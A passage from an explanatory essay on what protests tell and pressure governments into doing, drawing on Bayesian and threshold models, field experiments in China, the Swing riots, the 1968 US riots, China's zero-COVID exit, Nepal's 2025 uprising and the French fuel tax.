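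The timing fits her account, but it also fits others. The crowds may have shrunk because the protesters had got much of what they wanted. They may have grown in October because people saw the police hold back, and so learned more about the danger of marching than about the regime's record. By Lohmann's own reasoning, a marcher in November would then be less informative than one on 2 October, who took a much larger risk. Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* quotes a protester who remembered walking into the crowd alone, seeing the police and feeling no fear. That person may have known for years what the regime was like, and learned from the crowd only how many others were willing to object.

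Late in 1990 the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig. A large share said they had believed that their own actions made a difference. Opp's team thought that people protest because they overestimate their influence. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded and might have answered differently if it had failed. The survey also could not show that the respondents had overestimated their influence.

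### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that 30 per cent of a government's policies are bad. People protest against 60 per cent of the bad policies and, because they are sometimes mistaken or merely selfish, against 20 per cent of the good ones. When there is a protest, the probability that the policy is bad is

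(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56 per cent.

When there is no protest, the same calculation with the rates of silence, 40 per cent and 80 per cent, gives 0.12 / 0.68, or about 18 per cent. So the government learns something either way, since a protest raises the figure from the initial 30 per cent and silence lowers it.

Now suppose repression cuts both rates of protest by nine-tenths, to 6 per cent and 2 per cent. The table shows what happens to a thousand policies, of which 300 are bad.

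| | Without repression | With repression |
|---|---|---|
| Bad policies that people protest against | 180 | 18 |
| Good policies that people protest against | 140 | 14 |
| Bad policies that pass in silence | 120 | 282 |
| Good policies that pass in silence | 560 | 686 |
| Probability that a policy is bad, after a protest | 56% | 56% |
| Probability that a policy is bad, after silence | 18% | 29% |

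A protest is still as reliable a sign of a bad policy as it was before, because repression has removed the same share of protests against good and bad policies. But when there is no protest, the government's estimate of the chance that the policy is bad is now 29 per cent, almost where it started. Under these assumptions, repression mainly makes silence less informative. A ruler could easily overlook this, since the protests he does see are as reliable as ever. He loses the reassurance that quiet used to give him, along with 162 of the 180 protests that would have alerted him to a bad policy.

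Repression need not reduce both rates equally. If it mostly deters people with minor complaints, the rates might fall to 6 per cent for bad policies and 0.5 per cent for good ones, and the chance that a protested policy is bad would then be 84 per cent. If it deters everyone except committed opponents, who protest against good and bad policies alike, that chance would stay at 30 per cent. In either case, the chance that a policy is bad if nobody protests is 29 or 30 per cent, because people rarely protest even against bad policies.

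The example also assumes that the government knows what share of bad policies people protest against, which real governments don't know. To arrive at the figure of 60 per cent, a government would have to count the bad policies that passed without protest, and it has no list of those if it relies on protests to find its mistakes.

Even the 56 per cent is only a little better than a coin toss, and a minister who cancelled every policy that drew a protest would cancel 140 good ones. He would lose less by investigating. Rasmusen (1993) analysed political messages that show only that their senders took the trouble to send them, such as a demonstration with slogans but no evidence. Such a message can still be useful if it leads a politician to study the question, and its senders may go to the trouble because they expect the study to change his mind. For the dam, this would mean sending an engineer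 to compare the dates. Some autocrats may tolerate small protests for much the same reason, as the political scientist Peter Lorentzen has argued about China.

### Why a quiet country can revolt suddenly

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition seems weak. He called this preference falsification, which means stating a political opinion in public that one does not hold in private. Everyone who does it makes the opposition look weaker, which gives others another reason to do the same.

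In a hypothetical village of ten people, everyone privately wants the district officer gone. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before he or she will join in. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The schoolteacher, whose threshold is 0, protests in the square. Everyone else needs at least two others to be protesting, so nobody joins her, and the officer reports that the village is loyal apart from one eccentric.

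Then the officer fines a villager over a stray goat, and that villager's threshold drops from 2 to 1. He joins the teacher. Two protesters are enough for the other villager with a threshold of 2, three are enough for the next, and by evening all ten are in the square. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, so an official looking for a large change in opinion behind the revolt would not find one.

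Knowing what everyone privately thought would not have helped him much, since all ten wanted him gone from the beginning. He would have needed to know their thresholds, and people may not know their own thresholds until they have to decide whether to act.

Kuran used this reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. He pointed out that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1979, and that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who had organised the opposition from exile, was surprised. Kuran's 1991 article *Now out of Never* extends the argument to Eastern Europe, where people who hid their hostility to their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. On the day the Berlin Wall fell, the Soviet leadership was listening to a report on the Baltic republics' preparations to secede and did not discuss Germany, according to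 The New York Review of Books. A few months later the Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, asked East Germans whether they had expected the revolution a year beforehand. About three quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. Hindsight usually leads people to claim that they saw things coming, so this answer is more believable than the opposite one would have been.

Expectations can matter even when nobody's grievance changes. Lohmann gave an example in her 1997 essay. Ten people would each gain 1 from a revolt that succeeds if at least three of them join. Each person's cost of joining is a random number between 0 and 1 that only he or she knows, and each joins if that cost is below some cutoff *c*. One person's choice decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other nine join, so someone whose cost is exactly *c* is indifferent when

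36*c*²(1 − *c*)⁷ = *c*.

The left side is the probability that exactly two of the nine join. The relevant solutions are 0, about 0.036 and about 0.282. Nobody joins if everyone expects nobody else to. If everyone expects the others to use the highest cutoff, each person joins with a probability of about 28 per cent and the revolt succeeds about 57 per cent of the time. With the middle cutoff, it succeeds less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The grievance and the costs are the same in all three cases, so a minister who judged people's anger by turnout would be measuring what they expect of each other.

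These models are appealing but hard to test, because nobody can observe a threshold directly. After a revolution or a quiet year, a theorist can infer whatever thresholds would explain it. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, traced the popular talk of "Twitter revolutions" back to Kuran, Lohmann and two earlier threshold theorists, Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling, and complained that commentators had left out important parts of their theories.

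Researchers have used computer simulations to work out the theory's implications more precisely. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) applies Kuran's model to a simulated population to find which conditions make a cascade more or less likely. Another study, *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* ("If you go, I'll go too"), finds that when people move around less, their society systematically underestimates the potential for political change. It also finds that critics of a regime come to rate the chances of change higher than their more contented neighbours do, so a government's loyal officials could be among the last to suspect trouble. These results depend on the simulations' assumptions, and real people may behave differently.

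The central assumption, that a bigger crowd draws more people in, sometimes fails. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that more were going than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, apparently because they felt the march could do without them. The march was an annual event that the authorities allowed, so the students may have reasoned differently from people in Leipzig, where a larger crowd also meant more safety. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* points out that theories also conflict over whether a large crowd on the other side spurs people to do more for their own side or persuades them to stay at home.

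### Rarer protests that grow larger

If frightened people hide their opinions, a protest in a harsh dictatorship ought to be rare and alarming. Ruth Kricheli, Yair Livne and Beatriz Magaloni tested this idea in a 2011 working paper, *Taking to the Streets*. In their model, citizens who see others protest despite severe repression conclude that discontent must be deep, and some of them then join in. Where protest is common and carries little risk, it gives onlookers much less reason to change their minds. Using data on protests in autocracies since the Second World War, the researchers found that more repressive autocracies had fewer protests, but those protests were more likely to grow into mass uprisings.

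This result is closer to the version of the Bayesian example in which minor complaints disappear and a protest points to a bad policy 84 per cent of the time. It does not fit the version in which repression cuts both rates of protest equally and a protest remains just as strong a sign of bad policy. The result also suggests that a repressive government has less time to respond, because it may get its first clear warning only after an uprising has begun. A government that prevents protests from forming has even fewer cases from which to learn what causes them.

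The finding is uncertain for several reasons. Counts of protests across many countries usually rely on news reports, and in the most closed countries reporters may never hear about a small protest. If only the large ones enter the data, protests there will seem more likely to grow than they are. Some governments also repress heavily because they already expect an uprising. And people in a harsh dictatorship may protest only when the state is visibly weakening, for instance after a lost war or a split in the army. The weakness could then explain both why they protested and why the protest grew. Mass uprisings are also rare, so a few unusual cases can greatly affect the estimate.

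The public also draws conclusions from a crackdown. In September 1978 Iranian troops killed many demonstrators in Tehran, and larger protests followed. *Institutions, Repression and the Spread of Protest*, by Shadmehr and Boleslavsky, describes this and later cases. In Kyiv in December 2013, about 70 per cent of protesters polled in Independence Square gave the police violence of 30 November as a main reason for coming. About half of more than 4,400 people surveyed during the Gezi Park protest in Istanbul in June 2013 said they had joined after seeing the government's repression. These surveys could not include people who stayed at home because the violence frightened them, so they do not show whether it brought out more people than it deterred.

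In Shadmehr and Boleslavsky's model, the effect of repression can go either way because onlookers do not know whether the government is decent or whether the protesters' demands would do good or harm. The government might be a bad one blocking a useful reform or a good one using force to stop a harmful change. Repression makes onlookers think worse of both sides. The more often they believe a good government would have done the same, the more of the blame they put on the protesters, and the less likely they are to join them. In July 2013, a few weeks after the Gezi Park survey, pollsters asked more than 2,600 people across Turkey about the protests, and over 55 per cent agreed that foreign conspirators were behind them.

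## Do governments correct course when they are contested?

A minister may understand why people are marching and still do nothing about it. Comparing places with and without protests is a poor way to find out whether governments change course when they are contested. People protest more where the problem is worst and where they expect to succeed, so a government that gives way after a march might have given way without one. Some researchers have got around this by sending complaints to officials chosen at random. Others have studied places where unrest spread or did not occur because of something unrelated to politics, such as roads or rain.

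### Complaints to officials who already had the facts

China's environment ministry collects hourly readings from 24,620 large industrial plants, which account for more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. The readings are online, so anyone, including local regulators, can see which plants exceed the legal limits. Even so, about a third of the plants exceeded the limits in 2019.

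Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, used this system to study complaints that contained no new information about pollution. They randomly assigned the plants to three groups, and volunteers filed 2,941 complaints from May to December 2020. When a plant in the public group broke a limit, a volunteer posted about it on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental bureau. For a plant in the private group, the volunteer made much the same complaint privately, by direct message, on a government website or by telephone. The volunteers filed no complaints about plants in the control group.

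Plants in the control group broke a limit on 0.94 per cent of days. Private complaints reduced that rate by about 24 per cent and public complaints by about 62 per cent. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent.

Regulators had told the researchers that local politicians wanted them to go easy on important employers, but also that a protest over pollution could end their careers. To test whether publicity influenced them, the researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise got fewer than one on average. The bureaus answered 15.5 per cent of the ordinary posts. Their response rate was about 6 percentage points higher for the promoted posts, and they were over 60 per cent more likely to document an inspection. Buntaine and colleagues concluded that public complaints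 shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest.

These complaints worked mostly by putting pressure on the regulators, who already had the readings. The bureau learned from a post that somebody was angry and that other people could see it, which warned of trouble the bureau might face but added nothing to what it knew about the factory.

The new behaviour was better by the government's own standard, because the complaints corrected a failure to carry out an existing rule. Most of the large plants already owned the equipment needed to meet the limits, and some switched it off to save energy. Regulators do not seem to have compensated by neglecting the control plants. Separate monitoring stations found about 3.5 per cent less sulphur dioxide in cities where the researchers had put 95 per cent of plants in the complaint groups than in cities where they had put 70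 per cent, though a difference of that size could be chance.

The researchers had no data on what the plants spent to comply, so they could not say whether the cleaner air was worth the cost. They estimated that publicly reporting every violation would bring benefits of at least 360 million yuan a year. The estimate assumes that regulators would react to tens of thousands of posts as they did to the far smaller number in the experiment, when a complaint on Weibo was still unusual enough to worry them.

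Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) compared different kinds of pressure in an earlier experiment, *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*. They posted a request for help on the web forums of 2,103 Chinese county governments, in the name of an invented man. The request said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill, his son had school fees to pay, and his residential committee had told him that he did not qualify for the minimum income benefit. About a quarter of the counties received only this request. The rest received it with an added threat or claim of loyalty.

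| What the man added | Counties that replied | Replied where the public could see | Gave detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| His neighbours had the same problem, and they might do something about it together | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| He would report the matter to higher officials | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| He was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party | 36% | 25% | 18% |

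Both threats raised the reply rate. The difference between them could be due to chance, as could the small rise for party members. The threat of acting together was so mild that most people who commented on the draft expected it to have no effect. But it was the only addition that clearly made counties more likely to answer in public, perhaps because one public answer could reach all the discontented neighbours at once.

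A threat to complain to officials above the county contains no facts about the family or the benefit, so its effect came only from pressure. The other threat is harder to classify, because the man also mentioned that his neighbours had failed to get the benefit. A conscientious official might have answered more fully for that reason alone, since several refusals in one place could mean someone was applying the rules wrongly.

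Chen and colleagues measured how often counties replied, not whether they granted benefits. A county could reply courteously and still refuse every applicant, and because the family was fictional, nobody can say whether the original refusal was a mistake. Even if the replies did lead to help, some of it might have gone to people who made threats at the expense of those who waited politely.

The results of the two experiments also differ on one point. When the pollution volunteers threatened to take a complaint to a higher level of government, the local bureaus did not respond any more than usual. Buntaine and colleagues note that the ministry's central system already recorded complaints made through official channels, so the threat may have added little.

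In both experiments, people asked local officials to apply rules that the central government had made. Nobody argued that the pollution limits were too loose or the benefit too small, and nobody challenged the national leadership. An autocrat may welcome this kind of contestation because it makes his subordinates obey him. The results are much weaker evidence of how he would respond to people who thought he himself was wrong.

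### Unrest that changed how people voted

Unrest can also change a government by influencing the people who choose it. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines, and over the following months labourers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks and demanded money and food from farmers. The unrest became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the name that appeared on threatening letters. The labourers were poor and short of work. At most 3 per cent of the English population had the vote, and there is little sign that the labourers were trying to win it.

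Most of the riots fell between two general elections. The second, in the spring of 1831, was in effect a referendum on a bill to reform Parliament, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) located 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. After allowing for earlier election results and local conditions, they found that each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats.

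The average Whig share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. The researchers credit the riots with about half of this increase, but by their own figures the riots alone would have raised the share by 5.2 points, to 48.1 per cent, which is closer to two fifths of the increase.

Several checks count against the possibility that the labourers rioted mainly in places already turning towards reform. The riots do not predict how the same constituencies had voted in 1830, before most of the riots took place, and riots more than fifty kilometres away made no clear difference. The riots also spread along the main roads from the village of Sevenoaks in Kent. Aidt and Franck used each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks to isolate the part of the rioting that depended on the road network, and this method gave an effect about five times as large. Because the two estimates differ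 so much, the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Places far from Sevenoaks also differed from Kent in many ways besides the number of riots, and statistical controls may not remove all of those differences.

The prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that his principle was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". The Reform Act of 1832 took seats from nearly empty boroughs, gave them to the counties and the growing industrial cities, and roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the English population. This made Parliament somewhat more representative, which most later readers will count as an improvement. But the labourers who had rioted still could not vote. The courts hanged nineteen of them and transported nearly five hundred to Australia. Some farmers raised wages or put their threshing machines away, at least for a time.

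A royal commission on poor relief looked into the causes of the labourers' riots in 1834 and attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment. That year Parliament made poor relief harder to get. The riots informed the government and put pressure on it, but the pressure came through frightened voters, who used it to get a reform of their own.

The Act had other causes besides fear. In March 1831, a few weeks before the election, the bill had passed its second reading in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. In a later article, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared how members voted with events in the areas they represented. They found that petitions and peaceful agitation influenced members more than fear of revolution did. Violence in towns had some influence, but they detected no effect from rural violence.

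The two articles are compatible, because most members of Parliament did not live in their constituencies, whereas a voter in a market town could have seen the haystacks burning. Aidt and Franck also calculate that the bill would have failed without the petitions and agitation. But the majority was one, so anything that changed two members' votes was decisive, and they find that urban violence and the members' own political interests were each decisive too.

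In the United States in 1968, fear of riots seems to have moved voters away from the rioters' cause. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests drew more news coverage, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, and that coverage emphasised civil rights (Grossmann, *Racial Protest Violence and Backlash*, an interview with Wasow). The Democrats then did better in nearby counties. When protesters started the violence, the news and politicians' speeches turned to the need for order.

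According to a summary on PoliSciData, a site for students of political science, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near nonviolent protests. In 1968, violent protests probably shifted between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, which may have been enough to elect Richard Nixon.

Wasow used rainfall to estimate how the violence affected voting. Riots broke out in more than a hundred cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but fewer people riot in heavy rain. Rain in April should have no other effect on how people vote in November, so if wet and dry places voted differently, the riots are a likely reason. This method is weakened because neighbouring counties share their weather and often their politics, so there are fewer independent comparisons than there are counties. The effect of the protesters'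 tactics is also hard to separate from that of the period, because the best-known nonviolent campaigns came in the first half of the 1960s and most of the large riots in the second.

In an article by Blei, the political scientist Ryan Enos warned against applying these results to the present, because racial tension was near its twentieth-century peak in the 1960s and the riots then were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues had found a different reaction to the 1992 Los Angeles riot, after which local voters became more willing to fund public schools.

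A change in votes also does not necessarily correct a policy. The clearest correction of the period, the Voting Rights Act of 1965, followed a nonviolent march. That March, state troopers in Selma, Alabama, beat people marching for the right to vote, and television showed it to the whole country. Congress passed the Act that summer. Many white viewers in the North had known in outline that the South kept Black citizens from voting, but the footage of the march showed them how, and their reaction put pressure on Congress.

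The riots were also a source of information for the government. After the 1967 riots, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission, which listed police practices, unemployment and bad housing among the causes. Johnson mostly ignored its report, and Wasow's evidence suggests that white voters were by then asking for order. Yet Congress passed a fair housing law within a week of King's murder, while troops were still in Washington. The rioting may have helped that law pass in April and then caused its supporters to lose the November election.

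### The end of zero-COVID in China

For almost three years the Chinese government tried to stop every outbreak of COVID-19 with mass testing, quarantine centres and lockdowns that could confine a whole city. In October 2022 a man hung banners from a bridge in Beijing demanding an end to the lockdowns and the removal of the country's leader, Xi Jinping. Police took him away. On 11 November the central government announced twenty measures that shortened quarantine and told local officials not to test people excessively. But infections were rising, and some cities that relaxed their controls soon tightened them again. Shijiazhuang, near Beijing, cut back mass testing in mid-November and asked residents to stay at home again about a week later.

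On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, in the far west, killed ten people. Parts of the city had been under restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed that barriers had trapped residents or blocked fire engines, which officials denied. Residents marched the next day. Over the weekend crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and on dozens of campuses, many holding up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. Some people in Shanghai called for Xi to step down.

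By Monday police had filled the places where people had gathered, and in the following weeks they detained some who had taken part. Meanwhile, the government was changing its policy. On 30 November Sun Chunlan, the vice-premier in charge of the COVID response, said that the virus had become less dangerous and that the country faced a new situation. A week later the government let most infected people stay at home and dropped most compulsory testing.

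The protests may have caused this change. They came just before it, and Xi himself connected the two subjects, according to European officials who described his early December meeting with Charles Michel, the president of the European Council. Xi reportedly said that the protesters were mainly students frustrated after three years of COVID, and that the Omicron variant was less deadly.

A second explanation is cost. Local governments were paying for constant testing while their income from land sales fell, and youth unemployment in the cities had reached nearly 20 percent in the summer. A third explanation is that the government could no longer contain the virus. By the last weekend of November, officials were reporting about 40,000 new infections a day, a record, and Omicron was spreading in Beijing despite the restrictions. The government may have presented its failure to contain the virus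 as a decision to change policy.

The government started to loosen its policy with the measures of 11 November, before the large protests, so the protests cannot have been the original cause. But those measures don't explain why cities that had been tightening again in the third week of November abandoned the policy entirely in the first week of December. The spread of infection or fear of more protests could explain that. These explanations overlap, because more infections meant more lockdowns, which cost more money and made more people angry. The leadership has not published any record of its discussions. Most likely, a change was coming anyway and the protests brought it forward by weeks or perhaps months.

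The protests put pressure on the leaders and also gave them some new information. They added little about what lockdowns did to people, which the leaders could have learned from the economic figures or from two months of complaints in Shanghai that spring. But they did show that people in many cities were angry enough to risk arrest at the same time, which local officials had good reason to play down in their reports.

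Ending the lockdowns was probably right by then, but the way the government ended them did great harm. Only about 40 per cent of people over eighty had received a vaccine booster. Pharmacies ran out of fever medicine within days, and hospitals filled up in the middle of winter. The government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals by 12 January. In 2023, Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged thirty and over in the first two months, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. They extrapolated from obituaries at three universities and from internet searches.

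Many of these people might have died whenever the country reopened, but others would have lived if the government had spent the autumn vaccinating the old. Protesters holding blank paper could show that people wanted the lockdowns to end, but not how to schedule boosters. Scientists inside and outside China had been urging the government to vaccinate more old people since at least the spring, and their advice carried no threat of unrest.

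### Nepal, from a social media ban to an election

In 2025, Nepal was a democracy with a fairly free press, and its people had been able to read about corruption for years. Leaders of three parties had taken turns as prime minister for most of the previous decade. About a fifth of young people in the labour force had no job, and hundreds of thousands left each year to work abroad.

On 4 September 2025 the government of K. P. Sharma Oli blocked twenty-six platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, because they had not registered with the authorities. Families used these platforms to talk to relatives overseas. Young people also used them to share pictures of politicians' children with designer clothes and expensive cars, and many took the ban as an attempt to stop them.

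Thousands of people, some in school uniform, marched in Kathmandu on 8 September. When part of the crowd broke through the barriers around parliament, police fired live rounds. Nineteen people died that day. The home minister resigned, and that night the cabinet lifted the ban.

This might have ended the protests if the ban had still been the main grievance, but by the next morning people were protesting about the killings. Crowds burned the parliament building, the Supreme Court, the main government offices and the homes of several politicians. Oli resigned, thousands of prisoners escaped, and the army took control of the streets. More than seventy people died, including protesters, police officers, prisoners and people trapped in burning buildings.

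Activists then debated and voted on Discord, a chat platform, about who should lead the country. They chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who took office as interim prime minister on 12 September after talks with the president and the army. The president dissolved parliament and called an election for 5 March 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won it by a wide margin. Its candidate for prime minister, Balendra Shah, a rapper turned mayor of Kathmandu, defeated Oli in Oli's constituency.

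Oli's government may have learned from the first march how much people hated the ban. But the deaths made the cabinet retreat, and they would have done so even if ministers had known this from the start. On corruption, the protests added almost nothing but pressure, because the problem was already well known. Newspapers had reported it, courts had tried some of the cases, and voters had complained about it in one election after another, while the same few leaders kept returning to office in new coalitions.

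Restoring the platforms undid a clear mistake. The change of government is harder to assess. Voters removed discredited leaders at the polls, which is what Popper thought elections were for, although it took an uprising to bring the election forward by well over a year. But a change of leaders does not guarantee better policy, and a few months in office are too few to tell whether the new government will be less corrupt. The constitution and voting system were unchanged, and the new government inherited an economy in which many young people still went abroad to find work.

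## When does dissent make government worse?

Nepal's uprising removed a discredited government, but many people died, and it could have ended much worse. Thomas Hobbes thought nobody should run that risk. He wrote soon after the English civil wars, in which fighting and disease killed about 190,000 of England's roughly five million people, by the historian Charles Carlton's estimate. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that every form of government does people some harm, but that the worst of it is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of a civil war.

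### Hobbes and the need for a last word

Hobbes reasoned that people will always disagree about what is just. If the villagers think that justice means lowering the reservoir, and the factory owners think that it means keeping it full, somebody has to have the last word or they will end up fighting over the dam. In *Part II* of the book he therefore listed, among the diseases of a state, the doctrine that every private person may judge which actions are good and evil. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a related case for preventive policing, in case some future invention lets a few people cause mass destruction.)

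This is a good argument against starting a war over a gate schedule, but a weak one against a petition. Hobbes would answer that rebellions begin with opinions, but many countries have tolerated strikes and hostile newspapers for generations without a civil war. When protest does end in war, the protesters may not have chosen it. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth points out in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that the Syrian campaign of 2011 was nonviolent until Bashar al-Assad's government used military force against it.

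A government can also do more harm than a civil war. Cambodia's civil war of 1970 to 1975 killed perhaps 300,000 people, while the Khmer Rouge government that followed killed between 1.5 and 2 million in less than four years. This counts against Hobbes's view that civil war is worse than any government, but it doesn't support revolt either, because the Khmer Rouge were rebels who took power by winning that war.

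One of Hobbes's own examples suggests how suppressing dissent can harm a state. He wrote that the Athenians had made it a capital crime to propose renewing their war for the island of Salamis. Solon thought this would leave an enemy permanently at the city's gates, so he pretended to be mad and recited his proposal in verse. Hobbes concluded that a state should never limit its own power. But the limit here was a ban on dissent, and Athens escaped it only because Solon found a way to break it.

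### Burke and Huntington on what institutions provide

Edmund Burke objected that revolutions destroy knowledge. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he argued that any one person's stock of reason is small, and that old institutions hold what many generations have learned by trial and error, much of it never written down. If a crowd drives out everyone who works at a dam, including an operator who knows that the third gate sticks in cold weather, the new staff may mean well but won't know about the problem until the gate sticks.

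Burke accepted some change, and wrote that a state with no means of changing has no means of preserving itself. He wanted repairs, for much the same reason Popper later did. Nine years before Napoleon took power, Burke also predicted that the French army would eventually obey some popular general, who would become master of the republic.

An institution learns mostly from the people it has to listen to, which weakens Burke's argument. A landlords' court may have spent three centuries getting better at collecting rent without recording what the tenants know. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Simon Johnson and James Robinson tested Burke's view in 2011 by comparing parts of Germany. In some of them, French armies had abolished guilds and feudal dues and imposed a new legal code, which is close to what Burke feared most. Those areas did not do worse afterwards, and their towns grew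 faster in the second half of the nineteenth century. The study does not account for the damage done by the wars, though, and an occupying army with a ready-made legal code is better prepared to replace old institutions than most crowds are.

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), Samuel Huntington argued that dissent is dangerous when demands on government grow faster than the parties, courts and civil services that handle them. He thought schooling, newspapers and the move to cities cause this mismatch. He wrote the relationship as a ratio, in which instability rises with political participation and falls with the strength of institutions. Where institutions are weak, each group uses whatever means it has: students riot, workers strike, the rich pay bribes, and sooner or later the army takes over by force.

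Madagascar came close to this pattern in 2025. Young people protested for reliable water and electricity, and a survey of recent youth protests published by the LSE (2025) counted the result as a partial success because the president had dismissed ministers and promised reforms. But the army seized power (Goat, *Can Gen Z uprisings succeed where other protest movements failed?*). *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) finds that such movements often have no leaders, which helps them spread but makes it hard for anyone to bargain for them once the old government is gone.

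Huntington's critics reply that institutions often grow because people demand them. Parliament widened the vote in 1832 under public pressure, not because it had finished preparing for more voters. A ruler can also claim every year that the country is not ready, and where courts and parties are weakest, people have the least to gain from petitions and lawsuits. Huntington's ratio is more useful for explaining why an uprising turned out badly than for deciding when not to protest.

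### Who marches and who stays silent

Even orderly dissent can mislead a government, because the people it hears from are not a fair sample of the people its policies affect. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a small group has a lot at stake, each member has reason to pay for a campaign. In a large group with little at stake per person, most members free-ride, leaving the campaigning to others, even if the group's total loss is greater. Large groups tend to organise only if they can offer members something outsiders don't get, such as strike pay, or can force people to join.

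Suppose a safer gate schedule would save 2,000 village households 4,000 dollars a year each, but add 30 dollars a year to the electricity bills of 400,000 households in the capital. The villagers would gain 8 million dollars a year and the capital would lose 12 million. The villagers will march, but hardly anyone in the capital will march over 30 dollars. A minister who decides by the size of the crowds will adopt a schedule that costs more than it saves.

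He might still be right to adopt it. A poor family may need 4,000 dollars more than 133 richer families need 30 dollars each, and floods also kill people. But he would have to work that out himself, because the crowd in the square tells him about only one side of the comparison.

The people who lose from a policy without protesting can also be poorer than those who protest. In *Markets and States in Tropical Africa* (1981), the political scientist Robert Bates described how many African governments kept food cheap for city dwellers by paying farmers low prices for their crops. Farmers far outnumbered city dwellers but were scattered across the countryside, while a bread riot in the capital could bring down a government. Many farmers responded by growing less or smuggling their harvest abroad, so the governments learned of the mistake late, through shortages.

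Olson's argument applies to lobbying at least as much as to protest. The factory owners need only a telephone and a lawyer to lobby, so the minister would still hear from them if he stopped listening to marches. A minister who knows about the bias can correct for some of it, much as the leader in Lohmann's model subtracts the extremists. He can also ask people who have not come forward, as two economists did after a tax revolt in France.

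### The French fuel tax

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and raised it each year, to 44.60 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2018. The increase planned for January 2019, together with a separate rise for diesel, would have added about 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel. On 17 November 2018, about 280,000 people blocked roads and roundabouts, many of them wearing the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry. In early December, after riots in Paris, the government dropped the increase.

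The protesters had good reason to complain. The tax took a larger share of income from poorer households, and it was hardest on people who lived far from work or heated their homes with oil. Most of the revenue went into the general budget instead of back to these households, and the government had just abolished most of the tax on large fortunes.

Economists often recommend a different design, in which the state divides the revenue equally among all adults. Poorer people burn less fuel than richer ones, so most of them would receive more than they pay. For *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, Douenne and Fabre (2022) asked a representative sample of French people about such a plan shortly after the protests. According to Douenne, it would have left 70 per cent of households better off, but only 10 per cent of respondents supported it. Most respondents expected to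 lose money, wrongly thought the plan would hurt the poor most, and doubted it would help the environment.

*Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (2020), an earlier version of the study, estimated that correcting these three beliefs would have been enough to win majority approval. But only a small minority changed their minds when given accurate information, and opponents tended to discard good news about the plan. Pessimism about the tax and opposition to it reinforced each other.

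Many of the yellow vests were right about what the government's tax cost them, and the survey doesn't show otherwise, because it asked about a plan that the government had not offered in 2018. The survey does suggest that the government could not have ended the dispute simply by announcing a better design. But the interviews took place after months of argument, which may have created some of the mistrust they measured.

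The protest showed that the carbon tax was badly designed, because it put too much of the burden on people who had to drive to work. But it also stopped the planned increases, which were sound policy if one accepts that the price of carbon should rise. The government could have kept the increases and returned the revenue. Instead it dropped them and announced about 10 billion euros of help, mainly for low-paid workers and pensioners. The rate was still 44.60 euros in 2025. Those who stand to lose most from a warmer climate include people in other countries and people not yet born, who could not put pressure on the French government by blocking roads.

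### What campaigns against governments achieve

In 2006 Chenoweth, then a graduate student working on terrorism, doubted that unarmed resistance could bring down a government, and the political scientist Maria Stephan challenged Chenoweth to find out, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). They collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and mostly sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Their paper *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) reported that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth's 2020 essay extends the count to 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019.

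| | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
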